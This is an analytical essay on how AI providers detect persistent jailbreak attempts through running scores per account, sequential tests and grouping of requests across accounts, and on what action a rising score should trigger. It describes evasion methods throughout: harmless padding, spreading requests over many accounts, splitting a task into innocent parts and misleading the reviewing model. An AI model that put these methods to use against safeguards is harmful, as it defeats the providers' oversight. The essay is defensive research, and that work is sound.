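Disguise is the most direct sign of an attack, and it can make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two elaborate disguises on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Few ordinary users would accept that loss, so heavy disguise is fairly good evidence that somebody is trying to get past a filter. Lighter forms are weaker evidence, since programmers often paste encoded data and novelists write about crimes.

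Resemblance to known jailbreaks is easier to check. JBShield's 30 examples and the probe's low miss rate on published tricks both suggest that familiar attacks stand out. But a close match mostly shows that the sender has found a popular trick, which takes a minute to copy from a forum. A newly invented trick may match nothing in the provider's collection. Resemblance is therefore more useful for detecting an attempt than for judging the skill behind it.

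Rewording after a refusal shows that the sender noticed the block and kept going. Honest users do this too, like the nurse who rewords a question about a fatal dose. Cunningham and colleagues used a rougher version of this idea to identify the real attackers in their bounty programme. They counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, about 100 times the rate on ordinary traffic. They do not report how many people this rule misclassified. It would also miss an attacker skilled enough to be refused less often.

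Closeness to the threshold is the simplest of the four to compute and, for a single request, probably the weakest. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and that half of attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's land just under the threshold. A reviewer would then have to read about 100 near misses, on average, to find one from an attacker. But forty near misses on one subject within an hour, like account B's, would be much harder to explain by chance.

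## Adding up the attempts of one account

A safeguard can detect forty near misses in an hour only if it keeps a record of earlier requests. It also needs a rule for updating that record, and account B can look alarming or ordinary depending on the rule.

### From a single verdict to a running record

Sabolić and colleagues write a stateless classifier's verdict on a request x as C(x). A stateful classifier also uses a record S of earlier requests, so its verdict on request number t is C(x<sub>t</sub>, S<sub>t−1</sub>). An update rule U then produces the new record:

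S<sub>t</sub> = U(S<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

S<sub>0</sub> is empty. The definition lets the provider choose what S contains, such as a single number, a list of times or the text of the last hundred requests. The provider can also leave the filter as it is and use S only to decide which accounts to look at.

The idea comes from defences for image classifiers. Someone who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture can submit thousands of slightly altered copies and watch the results. In 2019 Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed flagging an account when a new image was too similar to earlier ones from the same account, and in 2022 a system called Blacklight extended the comparison to all users' images. Sabolić and colleagues point out that detecting attacks this way is harder with chatbots, because ordinary users also often send similar requests.

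Averaging is a simple way to combine an account's scores, but an average does not grow with persistence. Account B averages 0.73 over its three blocked requests, 0.59 after three rewordings and 0.47 after all forty, so it looks safer the longer it keeps trying. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that any weighted average has this problem. If every message in a conversation scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after four messages and after four hundred, and an alarm set at 0.7 never goes off.

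Corll instead starts from the highest single score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that look suspicious, plus bonuses for signs such as near-identical repeats. Four messages that each score 0.5 together score 0.95. In a test on 10,654 conversations, this formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Corll assembled most of the attacks from phrases in a public collection of jailbreaks, which suits a detector that searches for known phrases. It caught no attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous language. The formula only partly measures persistence, because four suspicious messages out of four count the same as forty out of forty unless they earn a bonus.

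### Counts and fading sums

The simplest way to measure an account's persistence is to count its suspicious requests within a time window. If a provider counts blocked requests over one day, account A never has more than one and account B has three. Over 30 days, both have three. This method therefore assumes that attackers are fast and that the provider knows roughly how fast.

Early network security detectors had this weakness because they looked for computers that probed a network at a high rate. Lin notes in *Adaptive Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Fast Detection of Port/Address Scan* that these detectors missed slow probes, and that attackers who learned the threshold could easily stay below it. If ten suspicious requests an hour set off an alarm, someone can send nine an hour, or 216 a day, without triggering it.

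A fading sum has no sharp cut-off. Each request adds its score, and the total halves every H hours:

S<sub>t</sub> = S<sub>t−1</sub> × 0.5<sup>(hours since the last request ÷ H)</sup> + score<sub>t</sub>

If H is one hour and requests are evenly spaced, account B ends its hour at about 14.5 and account A never gets above about 0.64. This rule assumes that evidence loses value at a steady rate and that ordinary requests add almost nothing. The second assumption is false for busy accounts. If a business sends 1,000 harmless requests an hour, each scoring 0.05, its total would settle at about 72, five times account B's.

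Slower fading helps catch patient attackers but makes this problem worse. If the total halves every hour, an attacker who sends one request a day with a score of 0.45 never gets a total above 0.45. If it halves every week, the attacker's total reaches 4.5 after 30 days, but account A's ordinary requests bring its total to about 6.4. The provider can fix this by ignoring scores below, say, 0.20. Account A's total then peaks at 0.89, while the attacker's still reaches 4.5.

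### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum has an allowance for ordinary requests built in:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + score<sub>t</sub> − k)

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test in 1954 to detect when a factory process had drifted off target. Applied to one account, the test keeps a running total, S. Each request raises S if it scores above an allowance k and lowers S if it scores below k, but S never falls below zero. An alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen level.

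With k at 0.20 and the alarm at 3, account B produces this record:

| Request | Score | Filter's decision | Change in S | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | blocked | +0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.74 | blocked | +0.54 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.55 | blocked | +0.35 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.45 | passed | +0.25 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.45 | passed | +0.25 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.45 | passed | +0.25 | 2.35 |
| 7 | 0.45 | passed | +0.25 | 2.60 |
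| 8 | 0.45 | passed | +0.25 | 2.85 |
| 9 | 0.45 | passed | +0.25 | 3.10 (alarm) |

The sixth rewording sets off the alarm, though all six passed the filter. If the requests are evenly spaced, this happens about 12 minutes into the hour, with 34 requests still to come.

Account A's three blocks raise S to 0.35, 0.42 and 0.38. Each ordinary request then lowers S by 0.15, so S returns to zero within three requests of each block and never exceeds 0.42.

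The floor at zero keeps an account's ordinary requests from offsetting later attempts. Without it, 400 ordinary requests would lower S to −60. If a thief then took over the account and behaved like account B, the alarm would go off after 246 rewordings instead of six.

Ordinary requests can still cancel out suspicious ones. If account B had sent two harmless questions after each rewording, S would have lost 0.30 for every 0.25 it gained and never reached 3. The rule assumes that scores average less than k in ordinary use and more than k during an attack, but mixing in harmless questions can bring the average during an attack below k.

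Some attacks evade a cumulative sum without any padding. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran one over conversations with open-weight models, and it raised an alarm in only about 12% of successful jailbreaks. They explain that the attackers had spread the harm over several messages, so the scores did not climb. A better way of adding up the scores would not have helped much, because the scores held so little evidence.

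### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, asks after each observation whether there is enough evidence to decide between two explanations. For an account, these could be "attacker" and "ordinary user". Each request contributes a likelihood ratio:

ratio = chance of this result from an attacker ÷ chance of this result from an ordinary user

The test multiplies the ratios together and stops when the product crosses an upper or a lower limit. If the provider accepts a probability α of a false alarm and a probability β of missing an attacker, the upper limit is roughly (1 − β) ÷ α and the lower limit is roughly β ÷ (1 − α).

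Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used the test to catch scanners, computers that probe a network for weak points. Jung's dissertation, *Real-time detection of malicious network activity using stochastic models*, explains that the test works there because harmless computers and scanners differ in how often their connections to new addresses succeed. If harmless computers fail 20% of the time and scanners 80%, each failure multiplies the ratio by 4. With α and β both at 1%, the upper limit is 99, and four failures in a row pass it by raising the ratio to 256. In traffic from two real sites, Jung and colleagues detected scanners after only four or five connection attempts.

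A provider could apply the same test to scores of 0.40 or more. If 2% of ordinary users' requests and 60% of attackers' requests score that high, each high score multiplies the ratio by 30 and each lower one multiplies it by about 0.41. With α at 1 in 10,000 and β at 10%, the limits are about 9,000 and 0.1. Account B's ratio reaches 27,000 on its third request, passing the upper limit six requests sooner than with the cumulative sum. Account A reaches the lower limit after three ordinary requests.

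This speed depends on assumptions that are hard to justify for chatbots. The provider has to know how often attackers get high scores, and attackers change their methods. The test also assumes that requests are independent, but the nurse who rewords a refused question will probably get several high scores in a row. The test would then flag the nurse on the third request, just as it flags account B, and the real false-alarm rate could be much higher than 1 in 10,000.

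The test also ends once it reaches a decision, so a provider has to keep starting new ones. Account A could go through 133 tests in a month. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one that month is a little over 1%. The cumulative sum is closely related to Wald's test, but it never clears an account for good. When the evidence points to ordinary use, S returns to zero and monitoring continues. It is therefore better suited to an account that could change hands or purpose at any time.

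### Speed against false alarms

The allowance k decides which accounts build up a total at all. With the alarm still at 3, the two accounts give these results:

| k | Highest S for account A | Account B sets off the alarm on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.60 (false alarm) | 3rd rewording |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 4th rewording |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 6th rewording |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 8th rewording |
| 0.40 | 0.22 | 40th rewording |
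| 0.50 | 0.12 | never |

If k is 0.04, it is below account A's usual score of 0.05, so S rises steadily from harmless use alone. If k is 0.50, it is above the score of account B's rewordings, so they lower S instead of raising it.

Bourazas's university lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), give the standard advice of setting k halfway between the usual average and the average during the change the operator wants to catch. This detects the change fastest for a given rate of false alarms. If scores average 0.05 in ordinary use and 0.45 during an attack, the halfway point is 0.25. A k of 0.20 is tuned to a slightly weaker attack, with scores averaging 0.35.

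The alarm level sets how much evidence the provider wants before anyone looks at the account. With k at 0.20, account B reaches 1 on its second request, 3 on its ninth, 5 on its 17th and 10 on its 37th. If the nurse's question scores 0.60 and each rewording scores 0.45, three rewordings bring S to 1.15. An alarm at 1 would flag the nurse by then, but an alarm at 3 would not go off until the eleventh rewording.

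The statistical software company SAS describes a common way to choose both numbers, based on the average number of readings before an alarm, which should be large when nothing is wrong and small after a real change. For readings that follow a bell curve, with k at half a standard deviation, raising the alarm level from 4 to 5 standard deviations increases the average wait for a false alarm from roughly 340 to roughly 940 readings. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes only slightly longer, about 10 readings instead of 8. Classifier scores do not follow a bell curve, and honest rewordings come in runs, so a provider would have to measure these waits on its own traffic.

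Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measured this trade-off for a detector that watches a conversation and tries to warn before the model gives a harmful answer. It converts its risk scores to log-odds and adds them up with a cumulative sum. They ran the detector with and without the sum:

| | With the cumulative sum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average warning before the harmful answer | 1.11 turns | 1.49 turns |
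| Attacks detected | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 7.9% | 13.8% |

The sum cut false alarms by more than 40%, but warnings came about a third of a turn later and the detector missed more attacks. Yan and colleagues set k to the average for harmless conversations, which is reasonable when a conversation lasts about five turns. But an account can send hundreds of requests, and with k that low, chance fluctuations would eventually set off an alarm on almost any harmless account.

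A small change in a setting can also have a sudden effect. When Corll raised the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.400, the share of attacks detected jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while false alarms rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. A group of attacks had the same highest score, 0.3, and the change brought them all up to the alarm level of 0.7 together. A provider that tests only one setting could miss how much its results depend on that choice.

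### What a rate limit leaves out of the record

A rate limit is a count in which every request scores 1, whatever it contains. One common design, the leaky bucket, is very close to a cumulative sum:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> − r × time since the last request) + 1

Here the allowance depends on time, at a rate r, and the server turns away any request that would push S over the limit.

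The limit caps how much an account receives, but it can hide how much the account tried to get. With a limit of 20 requests an hour, the server would turn away 23 of account B's 43 requests. The filter would block three of the 20 that got in, leaving at most 17 answers. If the log records only "limit reached", an account that tried 43 times looks the same as one that tried 43,000 times.

A provider can recover much of this information by continuing to count requests after an account reaches its limit. Storing the number of rejected requests and the times of the first and last would take very little space. These records would not show what the requests contained, because a server usually rejects them before any classifier runs. Many programs also resend failed requests automatically, so a faulty script could produce thousands of rejected requests without anyone attacking. The count is more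 useful alongside the scores of the requests accepted before the limit.

Rate limits can also give a slower detector time to work. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combined sequential testing with a limit on new connections to contain worms, which are programs that spread by searching for vulnerable computers. Some worms had infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within minutes. On an AI service, a rate limit could cap how many answers an attacker collects before the cumulative sum reaches its alarm level.

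### Harm split into innocent-looking questions

All of these sums can reveal an attacker only if the attacker's requests score higher than ordinary ones. An attacker can avoid high scores by splitting a harmful task into questions that each look innocent, then using a weaker model without safeguards to combine the answers. The safeguards may never block a request from such an account.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, 2025) built a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to measure how well attackers can get answers by splitting up questions, and whether a provider could detect it. They wanted questions that well-guarded models refuse, weak models get wrong and strong models without safeguards can answer. Of 4,800 candidates, only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology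 questions when asked directly, mostly because it refused, and 50.6% when the attacker split them up. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

The researchers first tried to detect the attack from single requests. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3, an open guard model, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the split questions. After training on examples of each attack, it scored 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

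They then moved from single requests to whole accounts. In one approach, they showed a classifier the account's most recent requests, up to about 100. This worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but attackers could defeat it by adding harmless ones. If 2% of an attacker's 400 requests belong to the harmful task, the account contains eight relevant requests, but the last 100 will include only about two.

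Brown and colleagues instead kept the 30 requests with the highest scores, however old they were, and asked a language model whether together they looked like misuse. In the notation above, S is the list of 30 requests, and U adds a new request only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring one on the list. Harmless padding therefore cannot push out a higher-scoring request.

The researchers tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. The list raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a larger open model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained version of Llama Guard. The list therefore helped most when the model reading it was good at seeing how separate questions fit together.

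Attackers could still raise the false-alarm rate of every classifier in the study by adding enough harmless requests. The detector's AUC of 0.86 also means that a harmless user outranks a harmful one about 14% of the time, which would matter a great deal where attackers are rare. However, the comparison may have been unusually hard, because the "harmless" users were asking parts of other biology questions from a test of hazardous knowledge. Ordinary customers would be easier to tell apart from attackers. The method also depends on each attacker staying on one account, since someone who spreads the questions over many accounts leaves only a few on each account's list.

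### Watching which way the scores move

A sum doesn't reflect the order of the scores, except through fading and the floor at zero. The order can be revealing because an attacker may use each result to choose the next request.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) use this to protect image classifiers. Their system looks for groups of similar images, then tracks the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the first image in the group. The researchers expect this probability to vary without a pattern in harmless groups, such as stills from a security camera. During an attack it tends to drift, because each altered image builds on earlier ones.

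To detect the drift, they use the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether scores are related to the scores shortly before them:

Q = n(n + 2) × sum over j of (r<sub>j</sub>² ÷ (n − j))

Here n is the number of scores and r<sub>j</sub> is the correlation between scores j places apart. The system raises a flag only for groups of at least 15 images, and only when a Q at least as large as the one observed would have less than a 2.5% chance of occurring if the order were random.

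Lee and colleagues compared their system with Blacklight, which looks only at similarity. They used 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, each 50 images long, for each of two standard image collections:

| | Attacks flagged | Harmless sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Lee and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| CIFAR10, Blacklight | 100 of 100 | 197 of 300 |
| ImageNet, Lee and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
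| ImageNet, Blacklight | 100 of 100 | 190 of 300 |

Nearly all of Blacklight's false alarms came from security-camera stills and noisy copies of a single picture, which are similar but harmless. When the researchers tuned Blacklight to avoid them, it flagged only 53 of the CIFAR10 attacks and 41 of the ImageNet ones. In a harder test with attacks mixed into other traffic, their own system had a false-alarm rate of 6% on ImageNet, compared with 42% for Blacklight on its standard settings.

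The system also identified attacks quickly, after an average of 20 images on CIFAR10 and 45 on ImageNet, while two of the attacks normally need at least 20,000 queries to succeed. An earlier defence flagged accounts that sent many images close to the classifier's dividing line, much like account B's near misses. Lee and colleagues argue that this alarm may come too late, because an attacker who has reached the line is already close to success.

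The same test would separate accounts A and B. When only neighbouring scores are compared, account B has a correlation of 0.53 and a Q of 13.1. A Q that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. Account A has a correlation close to zero and a Q of 0.02. Account B stands out because its high scores are clustered at the start.

Chatbot users could produce the same pattern innocently, because people often stay on one subject for a while. A novelist who works on a murder scene in the morning and a cake recipe in the afternoon will have a run of high scores, then low ones. Comparing only requests on the same subject would remove some false alarms, but the nurse's rewordings are all on one subject and each depends on the last refusal. Lee and colleagues tested only images, so their error rates are not a guide to how the method would perform on text.

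## Linking attempts spread over many accounts

A sender can easily defeat a running total for one account by opening more accounts. Account B set off the alarm at the ninth of its 43 requests. If its sender had dealt the same requests out in turn to five accounts, then with an allowance of 0.20 the cumulative sum would have ended between 2.00 and 2.71 on each, and none would have reached the alarm level of 3.

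The total also fails when many people share an account, as when a business sends all its customers' requests through one. The other customers' ordinary requests can keep the total low, just as an attacker's harmless padding does. If the alarm did go off, the provider would not know which customer to investigate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case with both problems. According to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account, to improve their own models. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Someone rewording a forbidden question could use the same kind of network,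 although these attacks were not jailbreaks. Google's threat intelligence team reported in 2026 that state-backed hackers and criminals already pool accounts and automate registration, which makes a ban less of a setback.

### Linking by identity

A provider can link accounts that seem to have the same operator, using evidence such as log-ins, phone numbers, payment cards, devices and network addresses. Anthropic traced the three campaigns mainly through network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. One company's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Another company used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to see.

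When users reach a model through another business, the provider depends on safety identifiers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises businesses to create one by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a fixed code that does not identify the person. Anthropic and Meta also accept such codes, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

The codes are optional, however, and a visitor who has not logged in may get one that lasts only for a session. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that blocking a code works only if the business stops the blocked user from opening another account. Someone who uses products from two businesses will usually have two unrelated codes.

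An identity link is only as reliable as the check behind it, and some checks are very cheap to pass. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average price of phone verification for a fake account at $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US. It was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID. These prices are for social media and shopping sites, and may differ for AI services. Some verifications also fail, and only 21% of the researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts through one large seller worked.

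Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a stricter check that requires a physical government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, from people who want certain capabilities or whose accounts come up in integrity checks. This is much harder to pass thousands of times, though honest users give up some privacy.

### Linking by content

Content grouping links requests that resemble each other, regardless of who sent them. Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that does this for their 2026 study of hacking tasks split over many accounts. In November 2026 Sabolić and colleagues adapted the monitor to catch people who keep rewording one request.

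In the adapted version, an embedding model turns each request into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub> + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If each request were represented by only two numbers, requests at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96.

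The system then compares the new request with the average vector of every existing group. If the closest group has a similarity of at least 0.6, the request joins it and shifts its average slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new group.

Once a group contains five different requests, a second language model reads them together and decides whether they look like an attack. If they do, the system refuses every later request that joins the group. Otherwise, the model checks again when the group reaches 11 requests, 23, 47 and so on, reading at most eight requests each time. A harmless group of 1,000 requests would need only eight reviews. If account B's requests all landed in one group, the second model would read them at the fifth request, no matter how many accounts had sent them.

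This version sends a group for review because of its size. Brown and colleagues' original instead adds up the highest suspicion scores in the group and compares the sum with a threshold. This sum is like an account's running total, but for a group, so a provider could report it as a pressure signal for a whole campaign.

Brown and colleagues tested their monitor on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. To catch 85% of the attack campaigns, it had to flag 4.3% of the harmless conversations, compared with 9.0% for a monitor that read one conversation at a time. Grouping conversations added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But the advantage of grouping narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

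Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor under 1,159 user IDs. It caught ordinary jailbreaks in addition to split tasks, because the attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak when they switched accounts.

### What grouping stopped, and what got past it

Sabolić and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI and the training programme MATS, gave their defender no account information. They used 35 harmful requests, 30 of which they picked because they had been hard for UK AISI's automated attack. Hard requests make the defender's task easier, because a longer search leaves more similar attempts to group.

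| | Filter alone | Filter with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Success of UK AISI's automated attack | 77% | 0% |
| Success of an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt | 80% | 9% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

The study counted an attack as successful if the defence let the harmful request through. No model answered the request, so the figures do not show how much help an attacker would have received. The researchers drew on 560,144 real chatbot prompts to measure false alarms but not attack success, so the study does not directly measure how many attacks grouping would stop amid real traffic.

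The false alarms are a serious problem. The defence would block 35,000 of every million harmless prompts (3.5%) instead of 3,500. By comparison, Anthropic's exchange classifier marked 0.05% of all live traffic for refusal. The real rate for grouping would probably be higher than 3.5%, because the researchers had removed borderline prompts such as role-play and mild profanity from their collection. However, they did not try to lower the rate, and a provider could use the groups to choose accounts for review without blocking anyone.

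A grouping defence has to put an attacker's attempts in the same group, recognise the group as an attack, and leave ordinary users alone. Sabolić and colleagues built attacks against each requirement. Attacks that kept the attempts from being grouped together succeeded on 97% to 100% of the harmful requests. Attacks that misled the second model succeeded on all of them.

The attack on ordinary users made the defence block popular, harmless topics, without trying to get anything through. Just 250 queries, about 0.1% of all traffic, raised the share of harmless prompts blocked by 5.2 percentage points. Each hostile query therefore denied ordinary users dozens of answers, and a provider might have to switch the defence off.

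Keeping the details of the defence secret would not have helped much. Attackers who used the wrong embedding model to plan their requests still succeeded at least 89% of the time. The researchers also tried grouping requests by their text, a summary and a guard model's internal representation of them, all at once. This stopped UK AISI's original attack, but the adapted version succeeded on 94% of requests.

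All of this counts against grouping by similarity alone. Real providers also have payment details, network addresses and the dates when accounts opened, and an attacker who disguises the similarity between requests still has to send them from some account and network address. Suppose that one group in 1,000 is an attack, and that the second model flags 90% of attacks and 3% of harmless groups. A flagged group then has about a 3% chance of being an attack. Suppose also that half of attack groups and 1% of harmless ones come from accounts that share a payment card. A shared card alone would then indicate about a 5% chance. Neither result would justify much action on its own, but together they raise the chance to about 60%, assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent.

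### Attackers whose accounts cannot be linked

An attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking parts leaves much less evidence, because the parts may not resemble each other and honest people also ask for each of them. In August, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* what a defender can do if the attacker also sends each part from a separate account, with nothing connecting the accounts.

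Their central argument compares two situations. In one, three strangers each ask for a different piece of code. In the other, a single attacker controls all three accounts and assembles the pieces into something harmful. The requests, accounts and timing are identical, so any rule based on them must make the same decisions in both situations. It either lets the attacker finish or blocks at least one stranger. A better classifier does not help, because it receives the same information in both situations.

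Sun and colleagues also worked out the price of protection. If a defender cannot tell an attacker's requests from honest requests for the same parts, and the attacker tries each part once, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee is:

lowest attack success rate = 1 − B ÷ D

B is the number of honest requests the defender is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. The study has 91 tasks made up of 365 parts. If each part also gets one honest request, the defender can stop every task by refusing one part of each, so D is 91, or 25% of the honest requests. If the defender is willing to block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and attackers still succeed 96% of the time.

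Defenders do better when honest customers return through familiar accounts and attackers use new ones. An ideal defender could then stop every attack limited to one attempt while blocking about 0.8% of honest requests. But in the same calculation, attack success rose to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

To test real defences, Sun and colleagues used programming tasks that well-guarded models refuse as a whole, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. They compared ten policies, including no defence, filters for single requests, an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor, and a privileged policy that knew exactly which part each request asked for. A policy counted as usable if it denied no more than 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. These are some of the results for kinds of task that the defences had not seen before, with one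 attempt per part:

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching harmless requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for single requests (Granite Guardian) | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Monitor adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Exact knowledge of parts, one record for all users | 0% | 25.5% |
| Exact knowledge of parts, one record per account | 100% | 0% |
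| Imaginary defender who knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Every policy that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed. When Sun and colleagues allowed a second attempt, with many honest users asking for the same parts, every attack succeeded. Even the privileged policy, which interpreted every request correctly, failed because it could not identify which accounts' requests belonged together.

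How well this result carries over to real services depends on how many honest users request the same pieces as attackers. When the researchers included only one matching harmless request for each attack request, the running summary cut attack success to 40% on the first attempt, though success rose to 84% by the fifth. Far more people need ordinary pieces of code than need an unusual step in growing a pathogen. Public data do not show how often honest and malicious requests overlap, and the study covered only synthetic programming tasks.

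We can also infer little from the result about someone like the user of account B. Forty rewordings of a forbidden question have the same purpose, and a provider may be able to recognise that purpose without knowing who sent them.

### Raising the cost of a new identity

Linkage can be useful even if it misses some accounts, because it makes attackers pay for more of them:

cost of accounts = (queries needed ÷ queries per account before a ban) × price of one account

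At 1,000 queries per account, UK AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers would need 660 accounts. Phone verification for those accounts would cost $172 at the American price and about $3,250 at the Japanese price. If better linkage limited each account to 100 queries, the cost would rise to about $1,720 or $32,500. The attacker would buy the cheapest numbers available, so a provider gains little from strict rules in Japan unless it also requires more from people with British or American numbers.

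These prices do much less to deter attackers who split a task across accounts. The split tasks in Sun and colleagues' study had two to six parts, so an attacker needs at most six accounts, costing under $2 in total in the US and under $30 in Japan. A finished jailbreak that works within a handful of requests is just as cheap to use. Raising the price of accounts therefore mainly hinders attackers who are still searching for a method that works.

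### Checking identity only for the riskiest capabilities

Asking every user for a passport would make it harder to open many accounts, but it would also burden millions of people who only want help with an email. Providers have started to reserve strict checks for their most dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme that gives users more powerful cybersecurity tools at higher levels of verification. Anthropic was more restrictive, giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI followed in May with a limited preview of a specialised model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

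In September OpenAI went further with its Astra model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a small group, including the US government, would get the model's full cybersecurity capabilities at first. Verified access can also help defenders whose requests ordinary safeguards block. The AI company Hugging Face said it had to use an open Chinese model to respond to a cyberattack because Anthropic's models refused to help.

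Within such a programme, a running total for each account is meaningful again, because a banned person can't just register under another email address. Someone could still steal a verified account or persuade its owner to share it, so the provider would have to keep watching for changes in behaviour.

These checks suit capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. They do not stop an attacker from collecting harmless-looking parts from a model that anyone can use. To address this, Sun and colleagues suggest controlling what people can do with the answers, for example by running code only in a restricted environment. That restriction works only while the code stays on the provider's systems.

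## What a rising score should trigger, from a warning to a police referral

A running total for one account or a linked group protects people only if the provider acts on it. The response could range from an extra log entry to a call to the police. Every response burdens the user in some way, and some of those users will be innocent.

### The steps a provider can take

The steps below run roughly from the cheapest to the most costly for someone who has done nothing wrong.

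| Step | What an innocent user loses | What it does to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | a little privacy | nothing yet, but it preserves evidence |
| Warning | some peace of mind | may put off a casual attacker |
| Stricter filter | some harmless answers | lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds |
| Slower service | time | lowers the number of attempts |
| Ended chat | the thread of a conversation | removes whatever the attacker had built up in it |
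| Temporary suspension | the service, for hours or days | stops attempts from that account for a while |
| Human review | privacy, since a stranger reads the chats | nothing directly, but it can show whether there is an attack |
| Ban | the account and any work that depends on it | forces the attacker to get another account |
| Referral to police | possibly their freedom during an investigation | can stop harm outside the service |

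The order of these responses is debatable. Many people would rather let a stranger read three of their chats than lose the service for a week, and a provider often has to read the chats before it can suspend anyone fairly. A suspension can also hurt a business more than a ban hurts an individual, because the business's own customers lose the service too.

A provider can make the filter stricter for one account with little effect on an ordinary user. Account B's forty rewordings passed because they scored 0.45 and the filter blocked at 0.50. If the provider had lowered B's threshold to 0.40 when the cumulative sum set off its alarm on the ninth request, the filter would have blocked the remaining 34 rewordings, at least until the sender found one that scored below 0.40. The same change would not have affected account A's ordinary requests, which score about 0.05.

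A provider can also limit the detail in an answer without blocking it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls binary refusal boundaries "especially ill-suited" to fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one could help an attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can, instead of either complying fully or refusing. It reports that GPT-5 was safer on such requests than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and much more helpful overall. This training is based on how dangerous an answer is. With a pressure signal, a provider could also consider who is asking, and give accounts with high totals only general answers on dangerous subjects.

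Slowing an account gives a reviewer time to reach it. Account B sent its last 34 requests in about 48 minutes. With a limit of two requests an hour, they would have taken 17 hours.

### How sure the provider needs to be

A provider should be surer of its ground before it bans someone than before it slows them down, and a simple rule from decision theory shows by how much. Let p now stand for the chance that an account belongs to an attacker. If the provider acts, there is a chance of 1 − p that it has harmed an innocent user, at a cost of C(false alarm). If it does nothing, there is a chance of p that an attack continues, at a cost of C(miss). Acting is the better choice on average when p × C(miss) is greater than (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The two are equal at:

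p* = C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

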